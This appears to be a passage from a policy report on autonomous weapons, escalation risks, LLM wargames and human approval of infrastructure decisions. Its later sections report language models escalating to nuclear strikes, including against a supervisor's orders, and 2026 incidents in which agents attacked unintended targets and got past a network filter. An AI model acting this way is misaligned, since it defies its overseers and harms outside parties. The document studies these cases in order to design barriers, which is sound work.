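His main reason is that a robot has no life to protect. A soldier who sees a stranger reach into his coat may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A robot can wait until the stranger draws a gun, or go closer to look, and the worst result is a wrecked machine. It also feels no anger or desire for revenge when a comrade dies. Its sensors may see through smoke or darkness, and it can combine reports from many sources faster than a person can.

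Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe, which psychologists call scenario fulfilment. The crew of the USS Vincennes did this before shooting down the Iranian airliner. A program need not have that weakness, though it may have others.

He also proposed an "ethical governor", a separate part of the software that would block any attack its rules did not permit. It would work rather like a safety instrumented system in a chemical plant. A robot could also record everything its sensors picked up, including crimes by the soldiers beside it, which people often do not report. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45 per cent of American soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines would not report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent person.

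In the example of the town, waiting for further checks could prevent many mistakes. A person the software has flagged once has a 16 per cent chance of being a combatant. If the software flags him again using independent evidence, the chance rises to 78 per cent, and a third independent flag raises it to 99 per cent. A soldier under threat may not have time for a third check. As with the reports from the Patriot batteries, a second check also helps only if it is independent, and software that has mistaken a man's spade for a rifle once will probably do so again.

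Much of Arkin's case applies equally to a drone with a human pilot. The pilot can lose the aircraft without dying, and the aircraft's camera records the attack. The only benefits autonomy adds are that it removes the pilot's anger, tiredness and wishful thinking, and lets the weapon keep operating if the communications link fails. But it also removes the chance that someone will refuse an unlawful order, as soldiers have sometimes done when told to shoot civilians. A robot will obey such an order if its owner has switched off the governor.

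An army would also have to want this restraint. A robot that waits to see a gun will let some enemies escape, and if the robot is expensive, its owner may prefer that it shoot first. Its recordings help a court only if the army keeps them and hands them over.

To settle the matter, investigators would have to compare civilian deaths under similar conditions in attacks where a machine chose the targets and attacks where people did. The people should include remote pilots as well as infantry, and the investigators should be independent of the army and the manufacturer. If people hit civilians by mistake in 2 per cent of attacks and machines in 1 per cent, investigators would need about 2,300 attacks of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They would have to measure total deaths as well as the rate of mistakes.

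No such comparison from combat appears to be public. Exercises could provide part of it by using actors to play farmers, wounded soldiers and people trying to surrender, but they can't reproduce every situation in a war. For now, experts mostly offer estimates. Simpson and Müller cite Arkin for the view that robots would probably lower the risk to civilians, and the British roboticist Noel Sharkey for the view that they would not. *Beyond the Ban*, by Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, describes a similar split between "techno-pessimists" and their opponents. It compares machines with real soldiers rather than with a perfect standard.

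The ICRC points out that supporters of new weapons often promise more humane wars, yet the most technologically advanced conflicts of recent years have brought widespread devastation. This is a fair warning that precise weapons do not make an army restrained. But it does not refute Arkin's argument, because people chose most of the targets in those wars, and commanders decided how many civilian deaths to accept.

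### What the public thinks

Arkin's evidence is missing, but there is plenty of evidence about what people think of such weapons. For the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 internet users in each country between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Participants used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how appropriate the six military uses of AI were. The most autonomous use was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". Participants also said how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

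| Country | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control (average agreement) | The autonomous defence system is appropriate (average rating) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.22 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.31 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.49 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.06 |

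The midpoint of the scale is 4, so people in every country agreed strongly with the principle, yet only the British on average rated the system as more inappropriate than appropriate. The wording of the question probably explains part of this difference. It described a defensive system that destroys "enemy units", which suggests that the system makes no mistakes and that no civilians are nearby. Some participants may have pictured a weapon like the Phalanx gun. Jungherr and his co-authors expect that a question about an attacking weapon would show a closer link between agreement with the principle and opposition to the weapon.

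The averages may also make the public look more accepting than it is, because people with stronger objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to give no rating. In France, 28.5 per cent of participants said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. The sample also leaves out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons.

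A general belief that AI benefits society predicted a person's rating of the autonomous system about four times as strongly as opposition in principle did. People who saw greater risks in AI were more favourable to the system, perhaps because they thought an enemy would have it anyway. Attitudes like these could shift after one widely reported atrocity or successful defence of a city.

Public opinion has some standing in the law of war through the Martens clause, which the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed in 1899. Under its modern version, in article 1 of Additional Protocol I, people in cases that treaties do not cover remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch has argued that fully autonomous weapons violate the clause. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can by itself make a weapon unlawful or only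 helps judges interpret other rules, and some say it has no role where treaties already regulate attacks.

A poll is weak evidence of public conscience, even on the broadest reading of that term. A majority can approve of something shameful in wartime, and most of the people in this survey had probably never thought about how a drone identifies a soldier. Surveys can help a government decide whether to support a rule requiring human control by showing that it would be popular, but they can't show that a weapon kills fewer civilians or that its attacks are lawful. In court, lawyers could cite the middle column of this survey's table in favour of a ban and the right-hand column against it.

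## Could autonomous systems start or widen a war?

An autonomous weapon could attack only lawful targets and still help start a war. Automated forces could react to each other before leaders can intervene. Governments could also feel pressure to strike first, and leaders could find it easier to choose war when few of their own soldiers are at risk. No war on record began because two automated forces reacted to each other, so the evidence for that danger comes mainly from financial markets and wargames.

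### Five minutes on a border

Imagine two neighbouring states, East and West, with automated defences along their border. Neither wants a war.

| Time | What happens | What a person with a few minutes could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Wind blows an unarmed Eastern drone 300 metres into the West | |
| 2 s | A Western gun turret shoots it down, and stray bullets land beside an Eastern radar post | Seen that the drone was drifting and let it go |
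| 5 s | Eastern software classes the bullets as an attack and sends a loitering munition that is already in the air | Asked the radar crew, who saw the turret firing at the drone |
| 20 s | The munition hits the turret and kills two mechanics | |
| 25 s | Western software traces the munition to its launch site and fires rockets | Telephoned the Eastern commander |
| 65 s | The rockets kill 30 soldiers | |
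| 90 s | Eastern software moves missile launchers out of their garages, and Western sensors report preparations for an attack | Left the launchers where they were |
| 5 min | Both defence ministers learn that the other side has killed their soldiers | |

Each program follows a rule that sounds reasonable by itself. An officer who spent two minutes considering the drone or the bullets would probably have ended the incident without a death. A pause helps less once the mechanics are dead, because an angry officer may order the rockets fired anyway.

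Moving the launchers kills nobody, but the West cannot distinguish it from preparation for an attack. In a fictional South China Sea crisis published by the US National Defense University's press (NDU Press, 2018), Chinese software similarly raises the readiness of logistics, cyber and space systems by itself.

Waiting would have been dangerous if the drone had been the first of fifty attackers. The West could have avoided much of this problem by letting the turret fire only at drones flying fast towards it.

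Delay alone does not end an exchange. If each side answers every attack with r attacks of its own, the nth reply to a single attack consists of rⁿ attacks. With r at 1.5, the tenth reply consists of about 58. Reaching it takes 200 seconds if each reply takes 20 seconds, and ten hours if each takes an hour. The slower exchange is just as violent unless somebody uses the extra time to choose a smaller r. If r is below 1, the exchange dies out. An army could program its weapons to reply with less force than they met, but it may fear that an enemy who knew this would take advantage.

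### Trading programs that reacted to each other

Stock markets have already had accidents of this kind. On 6 May 2010 American share prices were falling when, at 2.32 pm, an investment company's program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. American regulators later found that the program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster.

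In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The Dow Jones index was soon almost 1,000 points, about 9 per cent, below the previous day's close, and a few shares sold for a cent. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most prices had recovered by 3 pm. Researchers still dispute how much of this "flash crash" one seller caused, but prices could collapse without the programs malfunctioning.

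A fault at one company can also spread too fast for its staff to stop. In late July 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital began installing new software but missed one of its eight servers. When the software went live on 1 August, incoming orders accidentally triggered an old function still on that server. In 45 minutes, the function turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and Knight lost about $460 million.

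Knight's employees were on the loop throughout and had time to intervene, but they didn't understand what was going wrong. The firm's system had sent 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. As the losses mounted, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those malfunction too.

Markets have protections that armies lack. The exchange could pause trading in the futures contract for everyone at once, but nobody has the authority to pause two armies. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the flash crash. They cancelled few of Knight's trades, but Knight lost only money. East and West could agree that their weapons would hold fire for five minutes after a first shot, though each would worry that the other might use those minutes to attack.

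In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. A trading program can send thousands of orders a second, while a missile has to fly to its target and a battery soon runs out of missiles. Most rival armies also keep their weapons too far apart for an accidental exchange like the one on the border.

### Pressure to strike first

A state may also attack early because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND, an American research organisation, had this concern about AI. They thought its ability to analyse more data from more sensors could convince countries that their nuclear forces were becoming easier to find.

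Suppose a country relies on 100 mobile missiles hidden in forests. If a rival can destroy half of them, the remaining 50 are enough to ruin the rival in return. If better image recognition lets the rival destroy 95, only five remain, and the rival's missile defences might stop four of those. Attacking would still be reckless, since the last missile could destroy a city, but the country cannot be sure that its rival agrees. In a crisis, the country might launch early or let officers in the field decide whether to launch, even if the rival's software is much worse than it fears.

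AI could also calm such fears. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), which covers the same RAND work, raises the possibility that better analysis of an opponent's actions would reduce miscalculation. For example, a government would have less reason to panic if it could tell a military exercise from an invasion.

Faster defences can also help prevent or limit a war. A ship that can shoot down incoming missiles has less need to bomb the launchers on shore beforehand. In April 2024 Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of the roughly 300 drones and missiles that Iran had fired, and Israel replied with a small strike. It would probably have hit back much harder if hundreds of Israelis had died. But interceptors make a first strike more tempting if they protect the attacker's cities from the few missiles that survive it, and less tempting if they protect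 the missiles it would target.

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, watching for American missiles. A siren went off and the word "Launch" appeared on his screen, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). The satellite system eventually reported five missiles. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

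His reasoning about the number of missiles can be written as a calculation. Suppose a false alarm is ten times as likely as a real attack. An alarm then means about a 9 per cent chance of attack. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent. Software could do this calculation, but only if its designers had considered how many missiles an attack would involve.

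Petrov's case is good evidence that a person with a few minutes, a second source of information and some knowledge of the enemy can catch an error that the designers missed. It does not show how often people in that position get it right. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) notes that the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. People made the decision to shoot, and all 269 on board died. Petrov later said that he had been only about half sure, and that a colleague with purely military training might have reported an attack.

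The case also does not prove that he prevented a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too if he had passed it on.

### Wargames with people

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) draws on a wargame in which people commanded AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to signal resolve, which is risky because it leaves less time to back down if the other side ignores the signal. RAND's researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signs that an opponent wants to calm a crisis. They called their study exploratory, and a single game can show that such escalation is possible but not how likely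 it is.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes less alarming results from crisis simulations in early 2023, which were designed as a randomised trial. Players did not know how far a rival great power had integrated AI, and different levels of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. They still tried to combine several instruments of power, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. Both this finding and RAND's could be right, because CSIS tested how people respond to a rival's AI, while the unintended escalation in RAND's game came from the speed of the machines.

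### Wargames with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one language model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each copy could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models and three opening situations. All five models showed some form of escalation, which was often sudden and in rare cases included the use of nuclear weapons.

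Those models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results from 12 later models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders. However, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) argues that users can control much of this behaviour. It reports that two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier study's wargame substantially reduced escalation.

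A model's aggressiveness is hard to judge without knowing what people would have done. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared OpenAI models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models and experts made considerably overlapping choices, but the models could be more aggressive. Their aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers asked directly for a team's decision or had the model write out the team's discussion.

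*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with students playing through four crises, three geopolitical and one a wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second, depending on the model. Models and students both chose harsher actions as the crises went on, so some of the escalation may come from the scenarios rather than the players.

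In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged up to complete surrender.

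All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A buyer who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it much safer than it was.

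The rules of the game probably explain part of the escalation. A side gained territory by choosing more forceful actions than its opponent, and won outright once it had gained enough. The score did not count dead civilians, so a model that tried to win had good reason to escalate.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) made the incentive even stronger, using a prompt that described an academic game in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. Five of the nine models launched in most runs under every condition. In a scenario where it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. The game is poor evidence of what a model would recommend in a real crisis, but the results show that changing the language can change the advice.

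The models chose to use nuclear weapons far less often when they answered single questions instead of playing to win. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. The models chose either threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect the countries' real policies.

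The models' inconsistency is a more practical concern. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, with the options in a different order, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. But the most consistent model, Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often.

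None of these experiments tested a deployed military system. Patriot does not use a chatbot, and a language model that advises a headquarters would have its own instructions, documents and restrictions. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that researchers need to calibrate both the AI players and the games before relying on the results. Until they do, the percentages are weak evidence of how likely war is. The experiments are more useful as a guide to testing. An army should test the exact system it plans to use many times, with and without deadlines, and in every language its officers will use.

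### When fewer soldiers are at risk

Leaders may also choose war more readily if it will kill few of their own people. The American political scientist John Mueller found in 1973 that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold. If the same pattern held elsewhere, a war with 100 casualties would have about 30 points more support than one with 10,000. Later researchers found that people also care about whether a war is likely to succeed, so the effect of casualties could be smaller.

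Legal limits on war can also be weaker when a country's own troops face little risk. American law requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days, or 90 with an extension, unless Congress approves them. In 2011 President Obama's administration continued its air campaign in Libya beyond that limit. It argued that the campaign did not count as "hostilities", partly because the United States had no ground troops there and was unlikely to suffer casualties.

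People flew most of the aircraft over Libya, so this effect does not depend on autonomy. Machines that could also capture and hold ground would extend it to wars that now need infantry. That could help a government stop a massacre it would otherwise only condemn, but it would also make an unjust invasion easier. Casualties do not reliably restrain governments in any case, as Russia's enormous losses in Ukraine have shown.

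Uncrewed weapons can also keep an incident small. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth more than $100 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due. He said it might have killed 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone. An Iranian commander claimed his forces had spared an American aircraft nearby with 35 people on board. If both men were telling the truth, both treated uncrewed aircraft differently from crewed ones.

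However, Iran may have been more willing to fire because it expected a mild response. Suppose losing a crewed aircraft has a 10 per cent chance of leading to war and losing a drone has a 2 per cent chance. Drones then raise the overall risk if countries shoot them down more than five times as often as crewed aircraft. RAND's wargame also suggested that crewed forces may be better than uncrewed ones at deterring an attack.

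Clearer rules for encounters could reduce incidents. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at the think tank CNAS, told Breaking Defense that existing agreements are inadequate for uncrewed craft. Some require precautions that these vessels cannot take, such as keeping a lookout on board, and others apply only to crewed craft.

### The US–China statement on nuclear weapons

According to the White House, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some such commitment, all except Israel and North Korea.

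Both governments could easily accept the statement because neither had publicly sought to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Officials in either country can still cite it against anyone who proposes doing so. But the statement is not a treaty, provides for no inspections, and does not define human control. A proposed American law against AI-initiated launches would bind only the United States.

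The statement also covers only the final decision. It does not limit AI in early warning, in the search for enemy missiles or in the assessments that reach a president. It also does not cover conventional weapons like those on the imaginary border, which could start a war that forces a president to make that decision. The Soviet Union could have signed it in good faith in 1983, because its leaders kept the decision to launch for themselves. But they might have had only minutes to decide, based on a satellite warning that five missiles were on the way.

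## Which infrastructure decisions should need a person's approval?

Power grid operators sometimes have the time and information to prevent an accident, and sometimes have neither. The 2003 blackout in North America and the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal differ mainly in how much time operators had once things began to go wrong.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout spread out of control after a relay disconnected a line in Ohio at 4:05 pm, but the local power company, FirstEnergy, had been losing lines for an hour. According to the American and Canadian investigators, the alarm software in its control room stopped working soon after 2:14 pm, and nothing on the operators' screens showed that it had. No alarm sounded when a major line sagged into a tree and switched off at 3:05, or when two more failed at 3:32 and 3:41. Each failure left more power for the remaining lines to carry.

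The operators did get hints that their alarms had failed. A neighbouring company phoned at 2:32 about a line that had briefly switched off, but FirstEnergy's staff had seen no alarm for it. Computer technicians restarted a failed server at 3:08 without asking the control room whether the alarms worked. An operator didn't tell the technicians that the alarms were down until 3:42, almost an hour and a half after the last alarm.

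The investigators concluded that FirstEnergy might have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05. They also found that the company understood its own grid poorly, so even with working alarms, its operators might have hesitated to take such a drastic step. But they would have had up to an hour to decide. After 4:05 the failure spread across eight states and Ontario in less than ten minutes.

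### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout began with a voltage problem. Operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that a power line does both, producing reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and absorbing it in proportion to the square of its current. Suppose a heavily loaded line produces 60 units and absorbs 80. If the current halves, the line absorbs only 20, so it adds 40 units to the grid instead of removing 20. Lightly loaded lines therefore raise the voltage.

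Shortly after noon, power and voltage on the Spanish grid swung back and forth in two episodes, each lasting a few minutes. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure, reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, and the swings died down. These steps also left many lines carrying less current, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within Spain's limits.

The collapse came soon afterwards. The times below are from Bialek's account and the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), which presents the findings of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

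| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants begin cutting their output, by about 500 megawatts in 48 seconds |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 megawatts) |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 megawatts) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
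| 12:33:21 | Protection devices cut the ordinary power lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France shuts down and the blackout is complete |

Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The cascade took 27 seconds, from the transformer disconnecting near Granada to the total blackout. An operator could not have diagnosed it in that time, let alone approved a response.

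The automatic devices had mixed results. Those on the lines to France kept the failure from spreading to the rest of Europe. Another scheme disconnected customers when the frequency fell, as designed, but those customers had been absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting them raised the voltage further. Bialek adds that blocking the scheme would not have prevented the blackout. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says its defence systems worked as planned but could not have isolated an incident of this kind. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that more inertia would not have prevented the blackout either.

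Some devices also acted too early. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that high-voltage protection disconnected the transformer near Granada when its transmission side was at 417.9 kilovolts. Spain allowed up to 435. People had chosen the plants' protection settings long before that day, and the panel found that at many plants these settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

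### The decisions that came earlier

On the evening of 27 April, a power station in Andalusia became unavailable for the next day. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight but decided in the morning, after a safety assessment, that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day. In the last half hour before the outage, it called for more thermal power stations to help control voltage. The quickest offered to be ready in about 90 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025). Red Eléctrica would have had to call that station by about 11:00 to have it running by 12:32. The first significant voltage swings appeared at 10:30, so there was a chance to act, though this is much easier to see in hindsight. The voltage was still within limits then, and one more station might not have been enough.

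Red Eléctrica also had coils, called shunt reactors, that absorb reactive power. Its staff had disconnected some of them during the earlier swings, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the coils' capacity was connected, and the staff had no time to connect the rest because they had to switch each one by hand. In France, Bialek writes, about half of such coils can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly. Switching on a coil is a good candidate for automation because engineers know its effect and can reverse it.

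Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel's simulations showed more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and that the panel recommended automatic control of the coils. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a more cautious recommendation to analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach.

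Like FirstEnergy's operators, who had lost a warning system without knowing it, Red Eléctrica's operators in Spain lacked information. They had never had a real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what power stations were supplying, according to pv magazine. Several conventional stations were supplying less reactive power than they should have, and faced no financial penalty for it.

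Who was at fault remains disputed. Red Eléctrica insists that it "did not fail", and the panel did not assign liability. In April 2026 Spain's competition and energy regulator opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and several power companies, which had produced no results by August, when Bialek published his paper.

### What the cyber agencies advise

Both grids relied mostly on fixed rules, and investigators didn't blame AI in either case. Companies that add learned software to such equipment can use the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies. Under its four principles, owners should understand the particular risks of AI and check whether a simpler technology would do the job. They should also make specific people responsible for the system, test it away from live equipment first, and build in human oversight and a safe way for the system to fail.

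The agencies advise owners to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. If software changes how the equipment is controlled, they suggest involving a person under preset conditions, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold. This seems more workable than having a person approve every change when the software makes one every few minutes, as in Google's data centres.

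A model can also become less accurate as the plant changes, a problem engineers call *drift*. If a factory starts using a different raw material, a controller trained on the old one may choose bad settings even though nothing has broken. The agencies recommend setting safe operating bounds, watching for unusual behaviour and deciding in advance when the plant should return to ordinary control.

The agencies also want software whose decisions people can understand, but they say it is unclear whether current tools for explaining AI are adequate for industrial equipment. Good records matter more until that is settled. The agencies advise logging the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its commands from an operator's.

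To keep operators from losing their skills, the guidance recommends training them to check the AI against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or what they can see and hear. It also recommends that owners compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks a generator every hour, gives a false alarm in 0.5 per cent of checks and catches both of the year's real faults. Over the year, the operators will get about 44 false alarms and two real ones, and may well stop paying attention.

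The agencies are firmest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment, because they can produce answers that are plausible but false. But it can be hard to say what counts as a decision. A language model that summarises 300 alarms for an operator isn't formally making one, but if it leaves out the critical alarm, the operator may be as poorly informed as FirstEnergy's staff were.

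All of this is voluntary. The guidance also doesn't list the actions that need approval or specify how much time a person should have to decide, so each owner has to work out both.

### Why a safety system must be independent

Safety instrumented systems, which the agencies mention only in passing, are the strongest protection a plant has against its own software. Suppose an optimiser lets the pressure in a chemical vessel rise too high once every ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, an accident happens on average once every 1,000 years.

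Now suppose the company saves money by letting both systems use the same pressure sensor, and a false low reading from it causes one in ten of the dangerous rises. In those cases the safety system sees a normal pressure and does nothing. The yearly chance of an accident is then:

0.1 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.011

That is about one accident every 92 years, 11 times the previous rate, although neither system has become less reliable in its own tests.

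A learned safety system could share a weakness with a learned optimiser even if each had its own sensors. If engineers trained both on the same ten years of data, that data would contain no examples of a fault that first occurs in the eleventh year. A fixed pressure limit doesn't depend on training data.

The optimiser must also be unable to change the safety system's limits. A plant often makes more money running close to a limit, and every shutdown reduces production. An optimiser that can edit the shutdown pressure may raise it if its goal counts lost production but not the risk of an explosion.

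Attackers have tried to exploit the same weakness. In 2017 hackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia through its network and installed malicious software, later named Triton. They could alter the controllers partly because someone had left a physical key in the position that allows reprogramming. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which exposed the attack. An AI system with access to the same network could also have changed the limits, unless the key was in the position that blocks reprogramming.

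The drawback of independence is that a protective device can save its own equipment without accounting for the effect on the grid, as happened with the transformer near Granada. Engineers therefore need to coordinate the settings of many protective devices in advance, while keeping the devices separate from the software they guard against.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The law's introductory text describes these components as systems that protect people or equipment but are not needed for the infrastructure to work, such as water-pressure monitors. An optimiser that runs the pumps might fall outside that description. But the law's 2024 definition of a safety component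 also includes one whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover the optimiser. Companies and regulators are likely to argue over whether such systems are high-risk.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
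- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it;
- stop the system in a safe state.

The law also requires companies that use such a system to give the job to people with the training and authority to do it.

None of this requires a person to approve each action. An operator on the loop can satisfy article 14 if they understand the system and can stop it in time. The article requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. That requirement doesn't apply to a system that protects a chemical plant or a grid.

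These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and other listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Their complaint is reasonable, since CISA and its partners also found that international AI standards mostly address office computers. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly.

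### What the 2026 agent incidents add

In 2026, AI developers reported several cases in which their own agents acted on outside systems without permission. OpenAI found that its agents, while being tested for hacking ability, had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

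None of these cases was a failure of industrial control, and no agent is known to have opened a breaker or a valve. In the hacking tests, the agents were supposed to attack something, though not those targets. The cases are weak evidence of how often an agent running a waterworks would exceed its instructions.

They are better evidence about barriers. The developers knew these models well and had meant to confine them, yet the agents still reached outside systems. A utility with fewer specialists should not rely on an instruction in the agent's prompt, or on one network filter, to keep an agent away from the pumps. CISA's guidance recommends sending data out of the industrial network without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. An agent that only reads copied data can still give bad advice, but it cannot act on that advice. If a company does let an agent send commands, a separate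 device should accept only those on a short list, whatever reasons the agent gives.

### A practical division

The three questions about speed, reversibility and known conditions suggest how to divide these decisions.

| Who acts | Decisions | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A protective device, without approval | Opening a breaker on a short circuit; cutting the feed to an overheating vessel; switching on coils when voltage jumps; separating a failing grid | Engineers have tested the limits, and the device cannot change them |
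| Software, with an operator watching | Cooling a building; scheduling pumps; dividing work among batteries | A narrow range of settings and an automatic return to ordinary control |
| A person, before the step is taken | Disabling a safety system; changing its limits; restoring a collapsed grid; any step nobody has tested | Enough time, independent information and freedom to refuse |

A software update that alters what the system may do should be treated as a change of limits, and so should a decision to run the whole grid with less margin. Ofgem's scrutiny of NESO's plan to lower inertia served as this kind of approval, and it took months.

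Restoring a grid after a blackout should need a person's approval because an error can undo hours of work. Operators start a few power stations without outside power, build small separate networks around them, and then connect the networks. A small network has little stored energy, so switching on too many customers at once can bring it down. In Spain, several attempts to build these networks failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to restore those regions from their neighbours. Power Magazine lists uncontrolled renewable generation among the causes of instability. Software can help by calculating how much demand a network can take, but the operator may know something missing from its data, such as that a substation's phone line is dead.

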